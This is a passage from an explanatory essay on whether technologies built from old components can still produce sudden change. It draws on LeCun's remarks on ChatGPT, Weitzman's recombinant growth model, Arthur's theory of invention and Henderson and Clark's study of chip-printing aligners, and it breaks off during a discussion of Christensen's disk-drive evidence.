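# Can a Technology Built from Old Techniques Still Be Discontinuous, and How Should Forecasters Tell?

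## The claim that old techniques mean small effects

Technological forecasters try to estimate in advance what a technology will be able to do, how soon, and how much difference it will make. They have few good indicators, and people often use the age of a technology's parts as one. Most technologies consist of components, which are techniques or parts that existed before anyone built them into the technology. The time between a component's first appearance and the technology that uses it is its component age. People often reason that if everything inside a new machine has been around for decades, the machine probably won't change much, or won't do so suddenly. Two statements about artificial intelligence, one from 2017 and one from 2023, are good examples of this reasoning.

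### Somers on deep learning, LeCun on ChatGPT

James Somers, a writer and programmer, raised this possibility in MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017). He was writing about deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, which trains neural networks with many layers. The layers are made of simple units called neurons, each holding a number, and each connection between neurons has a weight that sets how much of one neuron's value passes to the next. To classify a black-and-white photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, a program sets the 10,000 neurons of the bottom layer to the brightness of the pixels, passes the values up through the layers, and reads the answer from the top layer. With random weights the answer is useless. Backpropagation improves the weights by working back from the error at the output, layer by layer, to find how much each connection contributed, then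 shifting every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. After millions of labelled examples, the network mostly gets the answer right.

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made this work for many-layered networks in 1986. Somers suggested that because nearly all the recent progress in AI rested on that one technique, the field might be at the end of a revolution rather than the beginning. He asked whether researchers had already got nearly all they could from backpropagation, in which case progress might level off. He hedged this with a "maybe", and he had reasons besides the technique's age: changing a single pixel could make an image recogniser fail, self-driving cars failed in conditions they had never met, and much recent work looked to him more like tinkering than science.

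In January 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a small online gathering of reporters and executives that ChatGPT was "not particularly innovative" in its underlying techniques. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, is a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. It writes by repeatedly predicting a word and adding it to the text. ZDNet's report of his remarks, *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*, records two separate claims.

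One of LeCun's claims was about where the techniques came from. ChatGPT uses the Transformer, a network architecture Google published in 2017. Its training is self-supervised, meaning the right answers come from the text itself, so nobody has to label it. LeCun had advocated that approach since before OpenAI existed. Yoshua Bengio built the first neural language model about 20 years before ChatGPT. LeCun credited Google's DeepMind with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and further training steers it toward the ones they prefer.

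LeCun also said that Google, Meta and about half a dozen start-ups had very similar technology, and that OpenAI was not particularly ahead of them. Carpenter (2023), in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative.'*, wrote that AI researchers generally agreed with the substance of LeCun's remarks. Carpenter also quoted a follow-up tweet in which LeCun said he was correcting a public perception that ChatGPT was a unique breakthrough.

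Neither claim is a forecast that ChatGPT would have a small impact on output, trade, work or daily life, and LeCun made no such forecast in these remarks. The nearest he came was a comparison with Watson, the IBM computer that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and, as Carpenter pointed out, never became the all-knowing assistant that people had imagined. But in the same talk LeCun expected generative art to be "a big thing". He did doubt that such systems could become properly intelligent, though not because their techniques were old. According to Digital Journal's *ChatGPT*, he said the systems were purely reactive, producing one word after another without planning ahead or anticipating the effects of their actions. He still holds a similar view. In March 2026, according to Oreskovic (2026), *Meta's ex AI boss is convinced his former employer is betting on*, LeCun's new company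 raised $1.03 billion on the bet that language models are the wrong tool for building intelligent systems.

### The argument in premises

The inference from old parts to small effects is easier to examine when one writes it out:

1. The technology's components are old.
2. People have already found most of what old components can do.
3. So no jump is coming.

The argument that old techniques mean small effects depends almost entirely on the premise that people have already found most of what old components can do. Without that premise, a forecaster can't infer anything from a component's age, because most of its uses might still be undiscovered. Some people in the field asserted a version of the premise at the time. Marcus's *Deep Learning*, a critical appraisal of the method, opens with a December 2017 remark by François Chollet, the Google engineer who wrote the Keras neural-network library,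 that the field had entered "diminishing returns territory" for most of the problems deep learning had transformed, such as vision and speech. Quartz's *There's only been one AI breakthrough* reports a related view from the investor Kai-Fu Lee in October 2018. Lee counted deep learning as the only breakthrough in AI's history, treated the headline results since as applications of it, and warned against expecting "a zillion discoveries". But his claim is about the number of discoveries, and one discovery with enough applications could still have an enormous impact.

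Somers's own account of backpropagation counts against the argument. The technique lay mostly idle from 1986 until 2012, when Hinton and two students used it to beat the best existing image-recognition systems. The main change in between was the supply of computing power. In 2011, a forecaster reasoning from the technique's age and disappointing record would have had good reason to conclude that its useful life was over. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum drew the opposite lesson. He told Somers that backpropagation had been "cool math" that accomplished little for decades until computers and engineering caught up, and that he hoped his own group's work would go the same way.

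A better version of the argument leans on other people's efforts and not on age as such. If the components had been enough, someone would have combined them already. This is a real piece of evidence, and one can say roughly how strong it is. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that some combination of known components would work. Let *q* be the probability that, if it does work, somebody would have built it by now. Nobody has. The odds that it works then shrink by a factor of (1 − *q*). With *q* at 0.9 the forecaster's probability falls from 50% to about 9%. With *q* at 0.2 it falls only to about 44%. (The numbers are for illustration; nobody has measured *q* for any real case.)

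So the dispute is about *q*, and the techniques' age is a poor guide to it. Time raises *q* only if people were able to try the combination during that time and did. Three things can keep *q* low.

- Something else may have been missing. Before about 2012 nobody could have made deep networks work well, however clever they were, because the compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) cost too much. An input like this is a missing complement: its absence keeps a set of known components from working together.
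- Nobody may have tried. Crawford (2019), an essay on the history of the bicycle, begins from the puzzle that a simple machine, needing no science and apparently no great insight, did not arrive in its modern form until the late 1800s. Better metalworking, wire-spoked wheels and vulcanised rubber explain why a *good* bicycle had to wait. They don't explain why nobody had experimented much earlier with a crude one, since a wooden frame and metal-rimmed wheels would have done for that.
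- Somebody may have succeeded and kept quiet. LeCun's explanation for the absence of a Google or Meta equivalent of ChatGPT was that both companies had "a lot to lose" by releasing systems that make things up. Meta had in fact tried. Its science model Galactica went up as a public demonstration in the fall of 2022, and after heavy criticism the company withdrew it within three days.

Progress since 2017 seems to count against the idea that old techniques were nearly exhausted. As of December 2026, systems descended from the ones Somers and LeCun discussed often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. But this is not a clean test, because laboratories also added new techniques, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and greatly increased the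 compute used for each model.

### A jump in what?

"No jump is coming" is also ambiguous. Ehrnberg (1995), in *On the Definition and Measurement of Technological Discontinuities*, reviewed the management literature on sudden technological change and complained of "great confusion" about what changes discontinuously. Her doctoral thesis, *Technological Discontinuities and Industrial Dynamics* (1996), defined a discontinuity as a change in the competences that a firm needs to design and make a product, as when machine-tool builders moved from conventional to numerically controlled machines. She wrote that such a change often brings a large shift in price or performance, so a discontinuity in her sense need not include one. Forecasters who study long-run trends use the word for a jump in a measured trend, sized by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrive at once.

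At least three things might be new or sudden: the technique, the measured performance, and the impact. They often occur together, which is probably why people infer one from another, but each can occur without the others.

A new technique can leave performance unchanged. When Somers visited Hinton in 2017, Hinton was working on "capsules", a new arrangement of artificial neurons modelled on the vertical columns of the human cortex. Capsules had not produced any dramatic improvement, but Hinton was sure the idea was right. Backpropagation had also gone most of three decades without producing a dramatic improvement.

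A large jump in performance can have little impact. The steamship *Great Eastern*, which Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, compared it with the trend in British warships and put the jump at around 400 years of progress in size. That figure depends heavily on the shape of the earlier trend. If ship size was already accelerating, as the warship data suggest, the jump is only 11 or 13 years. The ship was a commercial failure. It seems never to have filled its holds, it lost money for years, and its most useful work was laying a transatlantic telegraph cable, which it wasn't designed to do.

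ChatGPT was a jump in use without much of a jump in technique or measured performance. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people at OpenAI who made it. Jan Leike said that the same basic models had been available to software developers for almost a year before the launch. John Schulman said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and its predecessors. The team had added some conversational data, adjusted the training, and put the model behind a chat window that anyone could use. Within two months more than 100 million people had visited the site, according to Similarweb figures cited in Nolan's *ChatGPT was treated like the 'second coming of the messiah'*. A year after the launch, LeCun called the effect "a big surprise to everyone, including OpenAI".

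Website visits are an early and shallow kind of impact, well short of a change in output or employment, and "no jump in performance" means only no jump on the benchmarks people were using. Schulman also thought that ChatGPT was better at inferring what a user wanted, and Liam Fedus said the conversational data had helped a great deal, so a benchmark for usefulness in conversation might well have shown a jump. Even so, someone who looked only at the list of techniques in November 2022 would have had no warning, and LeCun, who described that list accurately, was as surprised as everyone else.

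### How old is a language model?

The premise that the components are old depends on where one stops dividing the technology, so checking dates is not enough to establish it. Simon (1962) argues in *The Architecture of Complexity* that in systems made of smaller systems, which are themselves made of smaller ones, it is "somewhat arbitrary" where one stops dividing and what one treats as elementary. Physicists once treated atoms as elementary, but nuclear physicists do not, and an astronomer may for some purposes treat a whole star as a single unit.

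ChatGPT divides in the same way, and its age at launch in November 2022 could be almost anything.

| What one counts as the component | First appearance | Age in November 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT, an earlier model tuned with human feedback | January 2022 | 10 months |
| GPT-3, the model family it grew from | 2020 | 2 years |
| The Transformer | 2017 | 5 years |
| Attention | 2014 | 8 years |
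| Neural language models | early 2000s | about 20 years |
| Backpropagation in many-layered networks | 1986 | 36 years |
| The calculus behind backpropagation | late 1600s | over 300 years |

Even one row of this table can be hard to settle. Attention lets a network weigh, for each word it is processing, how relevant every other word is, and blend in information from the others in those proportions. Bengio and two colleagues introduced it in 2014 as an addition to translation systems that read text one word at a time through recurrent layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) acknowledged that the best existing models already used attention. Its Transformer kept attention and removed the recurrent layers. Because it no longer had to process words in sequence, much more of the computation could run in parallel, and it trained in significantly less time. It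 also scored 28.4 BLEU on a standard English-to-German test, more than 2 points above the previous best. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones.

One can describe the Transformer either as a three-year-old component with something removed or as a new network architecture with its own variants of attention, such as several attention calculations running side by side. *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of the field, describes it the second way. Both descriptions are true, but they give opposite answers to whether the technique was new in 2017. These levels of description are easy to confuse. Digital Journal's account of LeCun's talk put Transformers at over 20 years old, which is roughly the age of Bengio's first neural language model.

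This matters for forecasting because any technology, including one that changed things overnight, can be called old if it is divided into small enough parts, or new if the parts are large enough. Saying that something "uses only old techniques" is informative only if the speaker chose the level of division beforehand and would apply it to other technologies. At the end of September 2017, three months after the Transformer paper, Somers argued that nothing fundamental had arrived in deep learning since 1986, which was true at the level of backpropagation.

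## Theories of invention by combining known parts

Almost any technology looks old when divided finely enough, and most theorists of invention start from that fact. The economist Joseph Schumpeter described innovation as making "new combinations" of existing resources, and Arthur (2007), in *The structure of invention*, traces the idea back to 1889. If they are right, failed and successful inventions both consist of old components. To tell them apart, a forecaster needs to know how many untried combinations exist, how many of them would work, and why people make particular ones when they do.

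### Weitzman's model

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) turned the idea into a model of economic growth. It compares invention to an agricultural research station crossing existing plant varieties to get better ones. *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models* (Privileggi, 2010) restates the model equation by equation. In the model's simplest version, people combine ideas two at a time.

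1. Start with a stock of *A* working ideas. They form *A*(*A* − 1)/2 different pairs.
2. Subtract the pairs that already existed one period earlier. The remainder, *H*, is the number of new pairs, and every new pair contains at least one idea that has only just joined the stock.
3. Spread the period's research spending, *J*, over the new pairs. Each pair succeeds with probability π(*J*/*H*). This is zero when nobody spends anything, rises with spending per pair (by less and less), and never exceeds 1.
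4. The period therefore yields *H* × π(*J*/*H*) new working ideas. They join the stock, and the process repeats.

A worked example in the essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1% of pairs succeed. It puts the cost of testing a pair at $1 million and compares the bill with the US economy of 2020, which produced $21 trillion. Rounding down each time gives these figures:

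| Round | Ideas in stock | New pairs to test | Cost as a share of US output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 7% |
| 6 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 728% |

From round 0 to round 6, people combine things in the same way and with the same success rate, yet the stock grows slowly for several rounds and then explodes. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) built a related model, in which people combine or modify earlier goods, to explain the Industrial Revolution. They argue that the underlying process has been the same for at least 200,000 years and was certain to produce a long slow period followed by a takeoff. In such a model, a sudden change does not need a new kind of cause. But their claim is about a change in the growth rate of whole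 economies, so it gives no reason to expect a jump from any particular technology. Many other models can also produce a curve that stays flat and then shoots up.

In round 6 there is no longer enough money to test every pair, and Weitzman's main result comes from this situation. When there are vastly more pairs than anyone can afford to test, spending per pair is close to zero, and for small amounts the success probability is roughly proportional to spending: π(*J*/*H*) ≈ *c* × *J*/*H*, where *c* is a constant. Multiplying by *H*, the number of pairs, gives about *c* × *J* new ideas. The yield therefore depends only on how much people spend on developing ideas, not on the number of possible combinations. If a society spends a constant share of its output on research, growth settles at a constant rate. Weitzman assumed the constant share, but Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant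 Growth*, showed that a society choosing its research budget optimally would also end up spending a constant share, provided that it starts with enough capital and that investment pays well enough to sustain growth.

Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited more by the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones than by the supply of potential ideas. His model contradicts the premise that people have already found most of what old components can do, and it implies that after a certain point they will never find most of it.

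Read literally, however, the equations give each pair of ideas one chance, in the period when it first becomes possible, and a pair of two old ideas never comes up again. The model therefore includes a version of the objection that "someone would have done it already". The strength of this objection depends on how much is spent testing each pair. Let π(∞) be the success probability with unlimited money, which one can read as the share of pairs that would work at all. Then *q*, the probability that researchers have already found a given workable pair, is π(*J*/*H*)/π(∞). In round 5 society can afford to test every pair properly, and *q* is close to 1. In round 6 the whole of US output would pay for 21 million tests out of 153 million, so *q* is at most about 0.14 if people choose pairs at random. A forecaster who gave a pair a 50% chance of working and then learned that nobody had built it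 would lower that estimate only to about 46%.

People don't choose combinations at random. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, repeats a remark that the economist George Akerlof is said to have made on hearing how many combinations were possible: weren't most of them like "chicken ice cream", which nobody needs to test? The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that sterile combinations mostly never even enter an inventor's mind. If inventors sort this well, they reach the good combinations first, and *q* is high for those even on a small budget. The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl assume instead that people get worse at sorting as the number of combinations grows, in which case good combinations of familiar parts could go unnoticed for a long time. I think this is the main disagreement between people who trust the objection and people who don't, and none of the models settles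 it, because each one assumes an answer.

### What one new component opens up

Counting only pairs understates the number of possibilities, since most technologies have many parts. Ten components allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 selections, because each component can be in or out. Excluding the empty selection and the 10 with a single component leaves 1,013 combinations of two or more. Adding an eleventh component raises the total to 2,048 − 1 − 11 = 2,036, and 1,023 of these include the new component.

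Adding one new part to a set of ten slightly more than doubles the number of possible technologies, and nearly all of the added ones consist mainly of old parts. On average, they combine the new part with five of the original ten. Someone who listed the ages of the components in one of them might correctly conclude that it was mostly old technology, even though nobody could have built it before the new part existed.

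The triode, a vacuum tube with three electrodes, is a real case of invention by combination. Lee de Forest made it in the early 1900s to amplify radio signals, but at first it didn't work as an amplifier. According to Arthur's *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, de Forest and several other engineers combined it with existing circuit parts in 1911 and 1912 to make a working amplifier. A slightly different arrangement of coils, capacitors and resistors produced pure single-frequency radio waves, which led to modern transmitters and receivers. Another arrangement turned the triode into a switch, which engineers used to build logic circuits and eventually early computers. These developments took about four decades, and most of the parts besides the triode were standard.

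Doubling the number of combinations need not produce a large improvement. Jones supposes that each combination has a productivity drawn at random and that people use only the best one they have found. How much the best one improves when the number of draws doubles depends on how common extreme values are. If productivities follow an exponential distribution, where extreme values are very rare, each doubling adds the same fixed amount, so an eleventh component helps about as much as the tenth did. If they follow a Pareto distribution, where extreme values are much more common, each doubling multiplies the best productivity by a constant factor. With a Pareto exponent of 2, the gain is 41% every time. Neither result depends on the age of the components. Jones also assumes that the draws are independent, which probably makes jumps look less likely than they are, because a part as useful as the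 triode improves many combinations at once.

### Combinations built around an effect

These models treat components as interchangeable tokens, whereas Arthur, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes how inventors use them. He defines a technology as a means to fulfil a human purpose. Each technology uses some effect, meaning a reliable regularity, and the idea of using that effect for the purpose is its principle. The parts make the principle work, and each part is itself a technology with its own effect and parts, sometimes five or six layers down.

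A turbojet pushes itself forward by throwing mass backward. Its main parts are an air intake, a compressor, a combustion chamber, a turbine that drives the compressor, and an exhaust. In the 1920s aircraft designers knew that planes could fly faster in the thin air at high altitude, but piston engines struggled to draw enough oxygen there and propellers had less air to push against. In 1929 the British engineer Frank Whittle considered rockets, a rotating jet nozzle, a turbine driving a propeller, and a ducted fan powered by a piston engine, all borrowed from other uses. He then thought of replacing the piston engine in the last scheme with a turbine. He later wrote that the idea seemed so obvious and simple that he found it odd he had taken so long. Hans von Ohain, working on the same problem in Germany, also arrived at a turbojet.

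Arthur counts an invention as radically new when it serves its purpose by a principle that nobody had used for that purpose before. By this standard the turbojet was radical, although compressors and gas turbines already existed. An architectural innovation, which changes how components link together but not their core designs, would normally be only an improvement. James Watt's steam engine was also an improvement, because Watt added a separate condenser to Thomas Newcomen's engine but kept its principle. Arthur points out, however, that Watt's improvement mattered more to the economy than many pure inventions did.

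Recombination can't be the only source of new technology, because there would have been nothing to combine at the start. Arthur (2009), in *Does Technology Evolve?*, adds that people occasionally turn a newly discovered phenomenon into a building block. X-rays are a clear example. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them by accident in 1895, and within two months he was circulating a picture of the bones in his wife's hand. A technology like this has a new component at its centre.

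Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, asked why some inventions are so much harder to predict than others. His answer was that inventors who work with unfamiliar components, or unfamiliar combinations of them, haven't yet learned what fails. Their inventions are less useful on average and also more variable, and a wider spread can produce more outstanding successes even when the average is worse. Suppose familiar combinations have an average usefulness of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar ones an average of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 2. If usefulness is normally distributed and a breakthrough means a score above 3, about 1 familiar combination in 740 is a breakthrough, against 1 unfamiliar one in 25. (I made these numbers up to show the mechanism.)

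An old technique can be unfamiliar. *Measuring technological novelty with patent-based indicators* (Verhoeven, Bakker and Veugelers, 2015) reports that Fleming measured familiarity by how often and how recently inventors had used a component or combination. A forty-year-old technique that everyone dropped thirty years ago is therefore unfamiliar, and so is a new combination of well-known techniques. Fleming's theory implies that forecasters should expect a wide range of outcomes from both, most of them disappointing.

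### Why nobody combined them sooner

When it seems that people could have combined old parts years earlier, they usually lacked a necessary complement, such as the computing power that backpropagation needed. Missing complements of several kinds have delayed many other inventions.

Sometimes the missing input is a part. In 1904 the German engineer Christian Hülsmeyer patented a device that used radio waves to prevent collisions at sea, and by the 1930s several people, including Guglielmo Marconi, had experimented with crude radio detection. Arthur argues that the most important British contribution to radar was a later invention, the cavity magnetron, a tube that could generate powerful microwaves.

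It can also be expertise. The bacteriologist Alexander Fleming saw in 1928 that a mould held back the growth of bacteria, which others had noticed as early as 1876. Isolating the active substance, purifying it, stabilising it and working out how to produce it took more kinds of chemistry than Fleming knew. A team of biochemists at Oxford did the work, and usable penicillin arrived 13 years after his observation.

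The missing ingredient can also be money, or a reason to spend it. Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and talked about it widely, and by the late 1930s many groups of physicists knew that it could be a powerful source of energy. Making a bomb meant separating two nearly identical kinds of uranium. One pass through a gas-diffusion unit could enrich the uranium by a factor of 1.0043 at best, so the plant needed thousands of units in a row, with seals made of a new plastic, Teflon, because the gas corroded ordinary ones. Nobody would pay for that until there was a war. In Weitzman's terms, spending per pair on this one combination then rose from near zero to a huge sum.

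The years before the missing input arrived don't raise *q*, so forecasters should count only the time since the last necessary input became available or cheap. Suppose people then try often enough to have a constant chance of finding a workable combination, at a rate of 0.2 a year. After one year *q* is 0.18, and a forecaster who began at 50% should still be at 45%. After ten years without success *q* is 0.86, and the forecaster should be down to 12%. The age of the oldest component doesn't change either figure.

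So the objection holds when nothing relevant has changed for some time and many people have tried. It fails when an input has recently become available or much cheaper, or when hardly anyone was trying. Whittle was surprised at his own slowness, which suggests that even experts can overlook a combination.

### Displacement as a rival theory

In Weitzman's model, ideas only accumulate, and a new idea never makes an old one useless. Many historians and sociologists of science think this misses how breakthroughs replace old ideas. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn distinguished normal science, in which researchers work within an accepted framework, from revolutions, in which observations that the framework can't explain pile up until a new framework replaces it. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, give the example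 of Mercury's orbit, which drifts in a way that Newton's theory of gravity could not explain. Einstein's general relativity explained the drift, and replaced Newton's force of gravity with curved space-time.

Economists have a theory of displacement that also goes back to Schumpeter, who wrote of "creative destruction" in 1942. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt put it into equations in 1992. In their model, according to The India Forum's *Innovation as Destiny*, growth is a series of small revolutions, each of which raises quality and makes the previous product or method obsolete.

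Funk and Owen-Smith (2012) also argue, in *A Dynamic Network Approach to Breakthrough Innovation*, that many new configurations are worthless and recombination theorists have few ways to identify the useful ones in advance. This criticism applies to component age in particular. An invention's components are fixed on the day it appears, but its effects depend on what later inventors do with it and with its rivals. If so, no list of components, old or young, could be enough for a forecast.

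The two theories overlap more than their supporters sometimes suggest. Li and colleagues accept that all creative thinking involves some recombination, and the turbojet both combined known parts and replaced the piston engine in fast aircraft. A displacement theorist would tell a forecaster to look for a dominant method with a weakness that its users can't fix, such as the piston engine's trouble at altitude. The forecaster would then ask whether the new technology avoids that weakness, giving little weight to the age of its parts.

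### Where the predictions differ

Theorists disagree about how widely successful inventors search. Recombination theorists expect breakthroughs to come disproportionately from people who join distant fields, while displacement theorists expect them from people who study one problem until they see what is wrong with the accepted answer. *The double-edged sword of recombination* suggests that the two may be complementary, since distant knowledge helps inventors move beyond familiar approaches and narrow search may show them where a new approach is possible. Fleming's version needs a different test because it concerns the spread of results. A study that compared only averages could find that unfamiliar combinations do worse and miss that they also produce more of the best inventions.

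The theories also differ on what happens to the older work. Funk and Owen-Smith call an invention amplifying if later inventors use its components more often because of it, and disrupting if they use them less. If breakthroughs mostly extend existing ideas, later patents and papers should keep citing the earlier work along with the breakthrough, but if breakthroughs displace those ideas, citations to the earlier work should largely stop. Li and colleagues compared the two theories on 41 million papers and concluded in favor of displacement.

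Jones uses the number of valuable new ideas to distinguish two kinds of growth by combination. If extreme successes are fairly common, as in a Pareto distribution, steady growth needs only a constant number of valuable new ideas each year. If they are rare, as in an exponential distribution, individual ideas are small improvements, and steady growth needs the number of valuable ones to rise exponentially. He reads the growth in patents and publications as evidence for small improvements.

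Timing is the most useful test for component age. If people exhaust old components, combinations of them should succeed less often as the components age, regardless of other changes. If old components are instead held back by a missing complement, their success should show no steady decline. Dormant techniques should revive soon after some input appears or becomes cheap, and more than one group should often succeed at about the same time, as Whittle and von Ohain did. But after any success, a historian can nearly always find some input that had recently changed, so the test is informative only if the forecaster names the missing input, and the price or performance it must reach, before anyone makes the combination work.

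## Case studies of technologies made from known parts

Unlike models of recombination, case studies can establish whether familiar parts have in fact produced sudden change, one technology at a time. Machines for printing computer chips, the digital currency Bitcoin and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR, a way of copying DNA) all consist largely of parts specialists already knew. Scholars picked these cases because something striking had happened, so the cases don't show how common such results are. But in each case someone else had nearly the same parts and achieved much less with them, and that comparison is more informative than the success alone.

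### Component knowledge and architectural knowledge

*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) tries to explain why seemingly minor innovations sometimes ruin established firms. Xerox had invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier, but when competitors began selling much smaller and more reliable copiers in the mid-1970s, Xerox took almost eight years to bring out a competitive machine and lost half its market share in that time. In the mid-1950s, engineers at the electronics company RCA built a prototype portable transistor radio from parts the company knew well, but RCA saw little reason to pursue what looked like an inferior product. Sony, then small and fairly new, entered the American market with a radio of this kind, and for years it made its radios with technology licensed from RCA.

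People usually sorted innovations into incremental ones, which refine an existing design, and radical ones, which rest on different engineering principles. The small copier and the portable radio fit neither description. Henderson and Clark therefore asked two separate questions. Does the innovation replace the core design concepts, meaning the basic choices about how each component does its job, such as using an electric motor to turn a fan? And does it change how the components link together? The answers give four types:

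| | Core design concepts stay | New core design concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Links stay the same** | Incremental: a better blade for a ceiling fan | Modular: a digital dialling device in place of an analog one in a telephone |
| **Links change** | Architectural: a portable fan, for a maker of ceiling fans | Radical: central air conditioning, for a maker of ceiling fans |

A portable fan has much the same blade, motor and controls as a ceiling fan. But its parts sit close together in a small housing, so motor size, blade size and housing weight affect one another in new ways. Henderson and Clark treated the differences between their four types of innovation as matters of degree. They also noted that many architectural innovations are set off by a change in one component, often in its size.

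Making a product takes two kinds of knowledge. Component knowledge covers the core design concepts and how to implement each one in a part, and architectural knowledge covers how the parts fit together and affect one another. Once an industry settles on a standard arrangement, engineers stop comparing arrangements and compete by improving the parts. Their architectural knowledge then becomes habit, built into who talks to whom, which information they ignore, and which fixes they try first. In the 1970s, for example, one carmaker designed an engine hood in a new, thinner and lighter steel, using methods that had worked well with the old steel, although nobody quite knew why. In testing, the hoods shook with the engine's vibrations.

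Engineers can see that they have something to learn from a radical innovation because its parts are unfamiliar. In an architectural innovation they recognise every part, so they wrongly conclude that they understand the product. A forecaster who judges a technology by the age of its components can make the same mistake.

### Five generations of chip-printing machines

Henderson and Clark tested this idea on the makers of photolithographic aligners, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. A technician coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and places a patterned mask between it and a light source. The light changes the exposed areas of the coating, and stripping them away leaves the pattern. Making one chip may take up to twenty rounds, and the aligner has to position each layer precisely over the one before.

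Henderson and Clark gathered development costs and sales for every product that any firm in the photolithographic aligner industry developed between 1962, when work on the first commercial aligner began, and 1986. They also interviewed more than a hundred people, including senior design engineers and marketing executives, and asked people who knew each company well to correct its history. Throughout the period the machines kept the same core concepts: a visible light source, a lens or other device to focus the image, an alignment system that used visible light, and a mechanical system to hold the mask and wafer. The way these parts were arranged changed four times.

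| Generation | Arrangement | Largest seller | Other leading sellers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contact | Mask touches wafer | Cobilt, 44% | Kasper, 17% |
| Proximity | Small gap between mask and wafer | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Scanning projection | Mirrors scan the mask's image onto the wafer | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First steppers | A lens projects the image, and the machine steps across the wafer | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10%; Canon, 9%; Kasper, 7% |
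| Second steppers | Larger lenses, with a fresh alignment at each site | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

The percentages are shares of all sales in each generation up to 1986, after adjustment for inflation. An earlier leader is missing from the table. Kulicke and Soffa sold the first successful aligner in 1965 and held nearly all of a very small market until Cobilt and Kasper displaced it by 1974. No firm that led one generation sold more than 21% of the next, even though in nearly every case it had invested heavily in the new machines. (The figures for second steppers are provisional, since those machines had only just come onto the market.)

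By 1973 Kasper supplied about half the market for contact aligners, and that year it introduced the first one that could also print in proximity mode, with a small gap between the mask and the wafer. The gap avoided the mask damage and wafer contamination that contact printing could cause. From 1974 nearly half the aligners Kasper sold had the feature, but customers rarely used it. Proximity printing became common only after Canon introduced its own machine later in the decade. Kasper's sales fell, and it left the industry in 1981.

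The contact aligner and the proximity aligner had the same components and did the same job, but they differed in the gap-setting mechanism and its links to the other parts. In a contact aligner, this mechanism only lifts the mask clear of the wafer during alignment, so its accuracy hardly matters. In a proximity aligner, it has to hold the mask at exactly the right height and parallel to the wafer, with nothing to rest against. Whether it can do that depends as much on how it connects to the rest of the machine as on its own design. Kasper treated the proximity aligner as a routine extension of the contact aligner and modified the mechanism slightly.

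When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper mostly blamed their wafer processing, which had been the main source of trouble with contact aligners. When Canon's aligner appeared, a team at Kasper evaluated it by the criteria they used for their own machines and called it "merely a copy". They missed the redesigned gap mechanism because it would not have seemed important on a contact aligner. GCA's engineers later called Nikon's stepper a copy too.

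Perkin-Elmer's engineers accurately predicted how the components of scanners and steppers would improve, but they did not foresee how better light-sensitive coatings and better lenses would work together to give steppers a decisive advantage. Forecasters are likely to repeat this mistake, since they can extrapolate every component's trend correctly and still get the comparison between the machines wrong.

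Kasper's aligner also shows how the "someone would have done it already" objection can mislead. A forecaster in 1975 could reasonably have counted Kasper's machine as a failed trial of proximity printing and judged the idea less promising, though the trial showed only that one poor arrangement didn't work.

Still, the sudden changes in this industry were in which firm led, and Henderson and Clark's evidence shows no jump in performance. The smallest feature an aligner could print shrank from 15 to 20 microns on the first machines to less than half a micron on some models by 1990, halving roughly every five years. Incremental work accounts for some of that: between 1968 and 1973 Kasper improved its contact aligners from 15 microns to 5. Proximity aligners printed slightly coarser patterns than contact aligners, but customers accepted that because they spoiled fewer wafers.

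There are other reasons for caution. Kasper also had trouble with its automatic alignment system, high-volume manufacturing and turnover in its top management, although Henderson and Clark considered the change in architecture a critical factor. A good proximity aligner also required some new component knowledge, because its gap mechanism had to be steadier. Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of architectural innovation.

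### Christensen and off-the-shelf parts

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School argued more broadly in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) that the innovations he called disruptive were generally straightforward technically, and used off-the-shelf components in an arrangement that was often simpler than earlier ones. A disruptive product starts out worse by the standards of the main customers and sells to people whom the leading firms ignore. It then improves until the main customers want it too.

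Christensen's best evidence came from computer disk drives. In 1981 a typical 5.25-inch drive held about 10 megabytes, while the 8-inch drives used in minicomputers held about 60. The smaller drive also took about five times as long to find data and cost four times as much per megabyte. Makers of desktop computers bought it anyway because it was small and the whole unit was cheaper. In Christensen's data, established firms usually led in developing new components, but newcomers usually led the moves to smaller drives. He attributed this less to the established firms' engineers than to their most important customers, who had no use for a small drive.

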